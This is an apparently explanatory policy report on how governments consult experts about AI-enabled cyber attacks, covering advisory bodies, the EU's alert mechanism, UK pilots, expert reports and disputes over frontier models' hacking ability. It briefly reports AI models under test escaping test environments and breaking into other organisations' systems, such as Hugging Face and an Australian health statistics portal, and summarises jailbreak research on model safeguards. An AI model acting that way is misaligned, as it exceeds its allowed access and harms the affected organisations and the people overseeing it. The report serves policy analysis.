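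The closest thing to an official reply came on 25 November, when the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber policy staff. A spokeswoman cited the Super Intelligence Force as part of a "whole-of-government approach" to cyber security. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, CISA had added more than 200 essential staff and expected to hire more than 400 others. It will probably still be smaller than it was in January 2025, since it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than it did then. More staff will help CISA respond to attacks but won't give it a seat on the task force. The task force can still hear from CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which is one of the departments the task force is meant to coordinate with.

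CISA would also have more influence with a permanent director, but none has been confirmed during Trump's second term. In early November, Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that Andersen was nearing the legal time limit on his acting role and that legislators and officials wanted to keep him. Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the data company Palantir. His hearing lasted less than an hour and dealt little with his plans for CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. Asked about the effect of CISA's staff cuts, LoSapio said he could not assess it as an outsider.

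### Advisory committees under American law

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that private interests were advising officials behind closed doors. It applies to most groups that the president or an agency sets up to get collective advice from people outside the federal government. The main rules are:

- The committee needs a written charter, and normally ends after two years unless someone renews it.
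- Its members must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent.
- It must announce its meetings in advance, hold them in public and make its minutes and papers available.
- An agency can close a meeting to protect secrets, including trade secrets, but it must give its reasons in writing.

The Act does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees, so a task force of officials can meet in private. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, a federal appeals court held that outsiders can attend such a group's meetings without bringing it under the Act, as long as they have no vote or veto. The Hindustan Times lists David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants in the Super Intelligence Force, so both can probably advise it in private. However, *Trump unveils AI task force*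 (Ruberry, 2026) lists Sacks as a member. If he has a vote and no longer works for the government, the task force's exemption will be harder to defend.

The Act covers PCAST. When PCAST considered a report on AI in scientific research in April 2024, it streamed the meeting, according to its minutes (PCAST, 2024). Its work on AI risk for the Super Intelligence Force should therefore be easier to follow than the task force's own discussions, except for any part that deals with secrets.

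A committee can be open without being neutral. OnMSFT described the first appointments to the current PCAST as giving it a strong AI and semiconductor presence. Executives know things about models that officials need to hear, but this council will write about how to hold companies like theirs accountable. Critics can cite the Act's balance rule, though courts have often been reluctant to decide what balance means.

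The government can exempt some committees from these rules. An earlier example is the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2024 to advise on critical infrastructure. The department set it up under a law that lets the homeland security secretary exempt committees from the 1972 Act, and the board's first meeting was closed to the public. At least 13 of its 22 members were chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the list in Rappler's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary, answered the concern that the board represented only the largest companies by pointing to its academics and civil rights leaders, according to SC Media's *CISA, DHS grapple with cyber risks in the age of AI* (2024).

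### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents, much as accident investigators examine plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. Its members were senior government officials and security experts from companies. It too was exempt from the 1972 Act, because it handled sensitive material. It published its reports but could not force anyone to give evidence.

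The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on Microsoft is the best evidence that this kind of board can be useful. Hackers linked to China had got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Nobody was legally required to act on these findings, but they were public and came from people with no obvious reason to spare the company. Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

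In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board and the AI board. The review board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished its work. In March the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let companies and officials discuss threats in private. According to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*, CISA told the council's members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name". Cybersecurity Dive later reported that CISA was still developing a replacement.

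Nothing appears to have replaced the review board itself. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators were those OpenAI had let in, and members of Congress had to write letters to find out more. A standing board could have chosen its own investigators and compared this case with the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, which involved the same testing contractor.

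Congress may bring something similar back. In November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes its main terms. The board would determine the causes of major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation and have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. It could not regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings.

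The protection from liability should make companies more willing to talk, for the same reason that pilots talk to crash investigators. The bill's success will depend more on whether the board can demand logs from an unwilling company. Putting the board in CISA is also risky, because CISA is part of the department that dismissed the last board. A board created by Congress would at least be harder to abolish than one created by a president.

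### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission picks up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms after an open call for applications. Under Article 68, they must have expertise in AI and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also aim for a fair balance of gender and geography.

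Members may not take instructions from anyone in their work on the panel. Each must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts. These rules are stricter than PCAST's, which allow an AI executive to sit as a member. However, the panel may struggle to recruit people who currently defend networks, because many security companies now sell AI products, which probably makes them providers under the Act. The people who built the newest models also cannot join while they work for the developers.

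The panel's main power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. It works as follows:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category with stricter duties. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider.
2. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, with the facts and a contact at the provider. It can include information that it gathered itself.
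3. The Commission informs the member states' representatives and may then use its powers over the provider. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

When the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can also ask the Commission to request it. In both cases the Commission decides whether to act. Still, none of the other three kinds of adviser has a legal route from a warning to an investigation, and the American task force can only recommend one.

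Article 90 began to apply on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A panel member who reads about a similar incident could now propose an alert without a company's invitation or a minister's permission. The panel can learn that a model is dangerous from public reports or from tests on models that anyone can buy, but unlike AISI, it has no regular access to models before release. The alert is therefore better suited to making the Commission act on a known problem than to discovering a new one.

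### From a speech to a bill in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the panel, and its ministers can act on expert advice as quickly or slowly as they like.

On 22 April Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a cyber security conference in Glasgow that AI was finding flaws in critical systems faster than people could fix them (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). He drew on advice from both AISI and Anthropic. He mentioned that AISI had tested Mythos, but his most striking evidence, that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, came from Anthropic. He argued that companies lack the government's secret intelligence but have engineers and speed that it lacks. He therefore asked AI companies to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence" with the government, and said buying off-the-shelf products would not protect the most important systems.

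The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the NCSC and the science and technology department, ran weekly sessions in which civil servants used frontier models to search the government's published code for flaws. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in model usage fees, or about £32 per finding, not counting the cost of staff to check them. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

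The pilot also produced advice that ministers could not have got from AISI's laboratory tests. Teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process, with people checking anything important. Models flagged possible flaws much faster than staff could review them. Many models close to the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones, so Britain could probably manage with older models for this kind of defence if it lost access to the newest American ones.

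Jarvis had asked for a partnership, but civil servants instead paid to use commercial models and built their own tools around them. They worked only on code that was already public, which they could share with AI companies with little extra review. The government plans a second phase with more departments and private code, where mishandling the code would be much more serious.

By October the total had grown, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. "Potential weaknesses" is probably a fairer description, because the first pilot's own account counts "findings", some of which teams already knew about and had contained by other means. That account reports that departments fixed the serious flaws they judged exploitable, but not that they fixed all 407.

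Narayan announced the next steps on 12 October, in the same speech in which he said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models. He warned that Britain was likely to suffer a breach like the one in Australia. Infosecurity Magazine set out the main measures:

- Narayan, Jarvis and the cyber minister will lead urgent work to find flaws in government systems with frontier AI. A central monitoring service had already cut the time taken to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight.
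- AISI, the NCSC and the digital and culture department will develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents.
- Jarvis will lead a programme across government to strengthen defences against cyber attacks.
- The government will seek changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

The first measure follows directly from the pilots, and the second responds to the summer's escapes from test environments. Jarvis had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer, but in October Narayan said it would come "soon".

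Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected that the package placed no binding requirements on AI developers. She told ITPro that ministers would consider stronger protections and explore changes to the bill, but had set no timetable and created no new regulatory power. Even the reporting rule might apply only to operators of essential services, which are the victims of such incidents, and not to AI companies.

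Her last point is the most serious, and the cases from the summer support it. Victims cannot report what they have not detected. A rule that covered only victims would have missed Australia's breach, and two of Anthropic's first three, until the developers disclosed them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules also need proper monitoring of what agents do, to catch incidents when they happen. AI companies are the ones who can see what agents do, because they hold the logs.

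Britain could copy the duty to report without copying the rest of the EU's law. The duty would be harder to enforce against companies based in California than against British hospitals or water companies, but the Californian companies want British customers and several have large offices in London. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot control, but as of October no new rule required them to comply.

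## How are independent researchers consulted?

Officials hear from most researchers who study AI and hacking mainly through reports written by groups of experts, and through hearings and consultations. In 2026 the US National Academies, an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a conference in Singapore each produced a report that covered AI and cyber attacks. The slowest took a year and the others took a few months.

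### The National Academies' rapid consultation

The National Academies are private non-profit institutions that advise the US government under a charter from 1863. Government agencies often ask for their advice. In April 2026, for example, they held a two-day meeting on securing AI systems at the request of the National Science Foundation (D'Amico, 2026, *Securing AI Systems*). They convened their consultation on AI and cyber security, published on 24 June, on their own initiative "in response to growing interest", with funding from the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund. Because no agency had requested it, none could steer its questions or was waiting for its findings.

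Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna wrote the consultation. Bliss runs a national security institute at Arizona State University. England is a consultant who recently retired from Microsoft Research, where he worked on building security into computer hardware. Vigna is a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, founded a team of competitive hackers, and leads a threat prevention group at Broadcom, which sells security software. All three declared no competing interests. Vigna's job at Broadcom is arguably a competing interest, because the consultation calls for sustained investment in defence, though his published biography mentions the job.

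The authors also took advice from five people outside the project:

- Andrew Carney of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research
- TJ White, a retired admiral who heads Texas Cyber Command
- Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley
- Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank
- Peter J. Weinberger of Google

They also discussed the subject with the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience. Bliss is a member, so this was not a fully independent check.

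Five more experts reviewed a draft: Hyrum Anderson of Security Superintelligence Labs, Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research, Yoshi Kohno of Georgetown University, Steven Lipner of SAFECode and Phil Venables of Ballistic Ventures. Under the National Academies' review rules, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound but do not have to agree with the findings. The authors receive the comments without the reviewers' names, and one or two outside experts check the revised text. The Academies later publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments confidential.

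The five reviewers did not see the final draft, and the National Academies did not ask them to endorse it. A minister who recognises a reviewer's name can't tell whether that person agreed with the report or what they objected to.

None of these 13 people took part as an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI. Bliss told ASU News (*AI is a cybersecurity problem*) that Claude Mythos Preview appeared while the authors were working. They probably had to judge it mostly from what Anthropic and AISI had published.

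Her remark also roughly indicates how long the work took. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so if the authors had started by then, they needed at least 11 weeks. That is within the "weeks to a few months" promised in the National Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*.

The Academies have worked much faster than this. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one of their committees produced 11 rapid consultations in about a month, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. The questions were narrow, and officials needed some of the answers within days. The Academies still describe the format as one for "narrowly focused topics", but the AI consultation set out to explore eight questions, ranging from tampering with AI models to national strategy. An official who wants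 a quick answer would do better to ask one question, such as how long hospitals would need to fix a sudden wave of newly found flaws.

### What a full study would have added

According to the National Academies, a full consensus study begins with the sponsor and the Academies' staff agreeing on the questions, duration and cost. A governing committee approves the plan, and the Academies then choose study members with a balance of perspectives. The members deliberate in private to avoid outside influence, and the public gets only brief meeting summaries that list who attended, according to a description published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016). The report normally contains findings and recommendations, and it represents the Academies' institutional position.

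The June consultation reflects only the views of its three authors. Its terms ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice, so a minister gets a list of options without guidance on which to choose.

The narrower range of views probably matters more. All three authors have spent their careers in computing. Before publishing, they did not have to reach agreement with someone who runs a hospital network or someone who thinks the AI companies are exaggerating, as a balanced committee might have.

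Still, a full study usually takes a year or more. One that began in April 2026 would probably have been unfinished in December, long after newer models had overtaken the ones it set out to assess. For this subject, the faster format seems worth the loss, as long as officials do not treat its findings as the Academies' official verdict. Bliss wants rapid assessments to run continuously alongside the longer studies.

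The Academies presented the result to policymakers and industry at a 90-minute public webinar on the day of publication. No one in government has a duty to respond to it.

### Two larger groups of experts

The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the report's secretariat. Bengio chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. They send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then a combined draft to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Eighteen companies commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

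Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The panel gives only technical feedback, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Bengio's team can therefore publish a conclusion that a nominating government dislikes, under a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government or contributor. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to anything in the text.

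A nominee gives each government someone who can explain the report at home. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The British and Indian technology ministers wrote forewords, and the organisers timed publication for a summit of governments in India.

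The report took a year to produce, from the start of planning in February 2025. Within about ten weeks of its publication, AISI's tests had made its statement about autonomous cyber attacks out of date.

Singapore instead brought experts together in person, at a conference on AI safety research in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome, the Singapore Consensus, in July. The 14 members of its steering committee include Chinese academics, an official from Singapore's digital regulator, and Chris Meserole of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean testing institutes. Neither of the other reports lists contributors from Chinese AI companies.

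The organisers got these rivals to agree partly by keeping to research priorities, which they expected to benefit every party with little competitive disadvantage. Officials can use the result to decide what to fund, but it offers little help in deciding whether a particular model should go on sale. It includes a guide to the priorities by policy area, starting with cyber misuse, and its recommendations include harder tests of hacking ability and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled incidents.

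Some experts worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio and three other members of the Singapore steering committee also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, as did two of the three lead writers in Singapore. Dawn Song, who advised the National Academies' authors, also sat on the Singapore committee. The same warning in all three documents is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from three separate groups.

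### Who gets to testify?

Legislators choose their own witnesses. The House subcommittee that oversees CISA held hearings on AI and cyber security in June 2025 and June 2026. The table sorts the eight witnesses by employer, using the witness lists in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Security to Model* (2025) and the committee's notice for the 2026 hearing.

| Type of witness | June 2025 | June 2026 | Total |
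|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company, or a body such companies fund | 1 (Microsoft) | 2 (Google, Frontier Model Forum) | 3 |
| Security firm | 3 (Securin, Trellix, Cranium AI) | 1 (Corridor Security) | 4 |
| Academic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society | 0 | 1 (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | 1 |

Seven of the eight worked for companies or for a group that companies fund. The eighth, Matthew Guariglia, worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. The count leaves out a joint hearing in December 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, because it also covered two other technologies.

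These numbers are small, and a person's current employer doesn't reflect all of their experience. Jack Cable, who runs Corridor Security, was previously a technical adviser at CISA. The subcommittee's members and staff also held closed-door meetings on AI before the 2026 hearing, according to CyberScoop, and may have met academics there.

Academics' absence still matters because much of their work is checking other people's measurements. At the 2026 hearing, a researcher who studies AI tests could have challenged Meserole's use of a software engineering forecast.

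Legislators can consult academics instead of companies. In March 2025 the UK's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy began taking evidence on offensive cyber operations, and both witnesses at its first session were academics, from Royal Holloway and King's College London (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The comparison with advice on frontier AI is loose, because the subject was state hacking, which companies have less reason to discuss in public.

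### Routes open to anyone

Researchers can send written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry without an invitation. In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent a submission on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its volunteers include AI safety researchers, software engineers and technology lawyers. Parliament published the submission, so anyone can check its claims, unlike those made in a private briefing. Campaign groups have a reason to follow bills and respond to them, but a lone researcher with a full-time job may not know that an inquiry exists.

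Departments also run public consultations. In early 2026 the UK's science and technology department, AISI and the NCSC asked for views on how to secure the computing infrastructure that AI runs on. The trade association techUK (2026) told its members about the consultation on 29 January, and it closed on 28 February. A company with a policy team can respond within a month much more easily than an academic can in the middle of a term.

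Australia allowed even less time. Its parliament set up a committee on AI on 20 August 2026, with 14 terms of reference, and asked for submissions by 14 September. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that this left only 16 working days. The deadline also fell before the public learned that an OpenAI model had got into the Medicare statistics portal, so submissions sent on time could not discuss the most relevant incident in the country. A committee can still call witnesses about it.

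Timing also limits what face-to-face briefings can achieve. In July 2026 Oxford researchers told British MPs that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). The next day, a House of Commons committee published a report with a similar warning, so the briefing came too late to shape it. Within two months AISI had lost early access to Mythos 5.1.

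Secondments let outsiders work inside government temporarily. Under the NCSC's Industry 100 scheme, people from companies work part-time with the centre while their employers keep paying them. They can see how officials use technical advice, and officials can ask them questions without a formal consultation. The scheme suits large firms best, since someone who works alone has no employer to pay for those days.

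Open letters are the quickest route because experts can write them without being asked. In June 2026, 42 security leaders used one to oppose the export controls on Anthropic's models. A letter shows a minister how many respected people object to a decision, but it rarely includes new evidence.

### What practising security researchers know

Practitioners can say whether researchers' questions are unusual because they know what defenders normally ask. Katie Moussouris did this when she assessed the Amazon report on Fable 5.

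Practising researchers break into systems with permission, respond to attacks, or look for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. They know roughly how long an organisation takes to install a patch and whether a flaw is reachable on a real network or only in a laboratory, and they can often tell whether a security team would notice an attack. Academics are usually better placed to run a careful experiment and publish the method, and AI companies have the logs of their own models, but neither group normally sees inside many different victims' networks.

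Some people do several of these jobs, so the distinction is not strict. Vigna is an academic who also works in industry and has run a hacking contest for students since 2003. The National Academies found several people like him, but they were senior and well known. People whose job is cleaning up after ransomware attacks are harder for a committee to find and have more reasons not to take part.

An independent researcher who has found a serious flaw without the owner's permission takes a legal risk by describing it to a public inquiry. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no defence for research in the public interest. In the US, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue.

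The time required also makes it harder for independent researchers to take part. Witnesses generally receive travel expenses at most, so a consultant who spends three days on a submission loses three days' fees. A company, by contrast, can send a salaried policy officer whose job is to influence the result.

Secrecy also excludes some independent researchers. The NSA's benchmark for frontier models is classified, and so is some of CAISI's testing. In the US, an agency or contractor has to sponsor a person for a security clearance, so an independent researcher may be unable to see the evidence that officials most want a second opinion on. Agencies could sponsor a small group of independent researchers, but this would limit what those researchers could publish.

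Independent researchers also struggle to get access to the models. According to the Paris Peace Forum, access to the most capable ones has improved mainly for national bodies and approved evaluators, and everyone else depends on arrangements that developers can withdraw. A researcher who criticises a company therefore risks losing access to its next model.

Computing costs add to the problem. Ten attempts at AISI's "The Last Ones" cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $850 in model fees, which many researchers could afford. But AISI has shown that newer models benefit from much longer runs, and runs ten times as long would cost roughly $8,500 for one model on one test. Researchers who can't pay for that will report a lower score, and readers may wrongly assume it is the best the model can do.

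The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies give about one dollar to AI safety and security research for every 400 invested in advancing AI, and that almost none of it goes to work on cyber attacks. The ratio leaves out public money, such as AISI's budget, so it overstates the gap somewhat. But the researchers the Forum consulted described a problem that more money alone would not fix. Funders told them that their work was too applied for a research grant and not mature enough for funding to put tools into use. Some threat scenarios went out of date while the researchers were still preparing their projects.

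Canada's research council and its signals intelligence agency jointly fund university projects on secure AI. The work is unclassified, so the researchers can publish their results. Japan's AI safety institute does not fund outside research, but in January 2026 it opened its exercises in attacking AI models to Japanese security firms. This lets practitioners show officials what they can do without writing a submission.

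The European Commission announced in July 2026 that it would draw up a plan for structured access to advanced AI, including what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. It also wants to encourage more outside evaluators. When the Paris Peace Forum published its paper that month, the Commission had not decided whether these measures would support independent researchers or only regulators and the people they hire.

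## What do experts say about the threat, and why do they disagree?

Experts broadly agree that AI makes hacking easier and that organisations need to fix their software faster. They disagree about whether Claude Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in capability, whether the danger comes from a model or from the software around it, whether attackers or defenders gain more, and why models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Some of these disputes are smaller than they look because the two sides measured different things.

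### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

When Anthropic announced the model in April, it claimed a "leap" in both finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, checked the two skills separately in June because a model can improve at one but not the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each new model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval is three to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but even the low end is well ahead of the trend. On the old trend, officials could have expected a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but Anthropic had it in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

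Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models. Mythos Preview's lead became clear on harder tests that came out later.

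Epoch AI could not measure models' skill at finding flaws in the same way, because no public benchmark was hard enough for the best models. It instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, so organisations were also searching much harder. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

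The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave one of the most sceptical accounts. They had already checked their code with several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs and may have had few flaws left to find, so this result is a poor guide to ordinary software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

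Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and assesses the severity of flaws more accurately. This could still matter a lot, because people have to check a model's findings.

Meserole, of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the new models continued a longstanding trend rather than making an unexpected jump. His examples from real software were all about finding flaws, where Epoch AI did not see a clear jump either. He gave no trend for writing exploits, where Epoch AI did find a jump. The two accounts therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, but a member of Congress who heard only Meserole would not have learned about the jump in exploit writing, the change that matters most to an attacker.

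In *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took a middle position. He thought Mythos Preview was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break in the trend. He also thought AI's hacking skills had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, pointed to an earlier jump, Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and urged policymakers to treat the accelerating trend as a national security risk. Neither argument for action depends on Mythos Preview being a leap, since a steep trend would reach the same threshold a few months later.

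Whether AI progress is smooth or comes in jumps matters for planning. If it is smooth, a government can estimate when the next dangerous ability will arrive and prepare for it, but if it comes in jumps, the government has to prepare well before the trend suggests.

Testers could settle the dispute about finding flaws by giving successive models the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each one finds. Results from later models will show whether the exploit trend has steepened. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. That fits a one-time jump better than a steeper trend, but two months is a short time to judge by.

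### Does the danger lie in the model or in the system around it?

When a government restricts a model, it assumes that the dangerous ability is in the model. Riegler and colleagues dispute this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, which they first wrote before the June export order and then revised to cover it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Common safety tests overstate harm. The researchers had a group of very small models try to get past the safeguards of two larger ones, with 225 attempts on each. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found nothing that would help anyone do harm. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61% and the human reader's was 46%.
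2. Tests also credit the model with work that other software did. In the team's own planted-flaw experiment, conventional analysis tools did almost all the work. In a separate study that they cite, the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on its scaffold.
3. A developer's test result is therefore a minimum. It shows what the developer's own prompts and tools brought out of the model, and someone with better tools may get more.
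4. Restricting a model limits only one part of what an attacker uses. The authors call restriction "necessary but not sufficient".
5. Whoever builds and controls the whole system should have a duty to assess it. EU law has no clear category for someone who builds a scaffold. Under European Commission guidance, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold takes none.

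Amazon's jailbreak report is their main example. It described what a model did with a particular prompt on a particular task, and the government responded by restricting the model.

The evidence for these steps varies in quality. In the first step, one author judged each response once and did not record the individual decisions. Three automated graders confirmed that GPT-4o was far more easily misled, but they also found some harmful content in 2% to 12% of Claude's responses. The experiment also tested safeguards, not hacking skill. Misjudging a result is much less likely on a cyber range, where a model either takes over the network or doesn't.

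The second step has a larger gap. Riegler and colleagues used only one small model in their planted-flaw experiment, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether a larger model would manage without the scaffold, which is what a government needs to know about a frontier model. Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert-level tasks with only a simple scaffold, which suggests that the strongest models need less help. The range of 20% to 80% is better evidence for Riegler and colleagues' view, because the researchers in that study kept a frontier model fixed and changed only the scaffold.

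Riegler and colleagues answer the objection that restrictions buy time for defenders. They agree that restrictions do, but only against particular exploits in particular products, because they think the general ability has already spread. They give three pieces of evidence:

- GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks.
- Other researchers used an open-weight model and an automated search for better scaffolds to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser.
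- The US government lifted its export controls in less than three weeks.

Only the browser flaws are good evidence that the ability has spread. GPT-5.5 came from another American company that could also filter or withdraw its model, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. The short life of the export controls reflects what the government was willing to do, and it gave attackers no new ability. The browser search shows that people can already find serious flaws without a restricted model, though it took a cluster of 192 graphics processors a week. A state could easily afford this, but many criminals could not.

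Kimi K3 is evidence against them, because it still produced none of the most serious exploits more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore seems to have given defenders at least that much extra time against one important ability.

Another objection is that building a good scaffold takes expertise, so restricting models still stops most attackers. Riegler and colleagues reply that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once someone publishes it. But less capable attackers matter too. Meserole warned Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that once didn't justify a skilled hacker's effort. Restrictions may therefore help a small hospital even if they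 do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

Meserole also described how abilities can spread without scaffolds, through distillation. A developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and the new model can pick up the stronger model's skills without its safeguards. Limiting who can use a model also makes large-scale distillation harder. The National Academies concluded that long-term security will depend more on making systems resilient than on restricting access.

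A government institute could measure how much the model and the scaffold each contribute by running several models of different sizes with several scaffolds on the same real software. If the model matters more, limits on access to models are worth a lot of effort. If the scaffold matters more, open-weight models and published tools may already give attackers much of what those limits are meant to deny them.

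### Who gains, attackers or defenders?

The National Academies' consultation, which has three authors, expects attackers to benefit first. It explains that AI can reduce the steps and time attackers need for tasks such as finding flaws and deceiving people. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install fixes without breaking anything. They also have to protect every system, whereas an attacker needs only one way in.

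The authors think defenders could gain a longer-term advantage that attackers would find hard to copy, because defenders can see inside their own systems. AI could continuously search these systems for flaws, repair them and test the repairs on detailed simulated copies. According to the National Academies, they call the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic", but they do not say when they expect the outlook to improve.

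In their historical comparison, organisations in the late 1990s connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them, and security improved only after major incidents. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the comparison, said in the National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change.

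*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar forecast a year earlier, based on benchmarks, published research and a survey of experts. The experts expected AI to keep favouring attackers, with the gap gradually narrowing. The researchers found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders used it little, especially for fixing flaws and installing the fixes. The two forecasts are not independent, because Dawn Song co-wrote the 2025 paper and advised on the National Academies publication, which cites it.

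Six agency heads signed Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence within months. They did not say which side would come out ahead, and they gave no figures. They told organisations to do five things:

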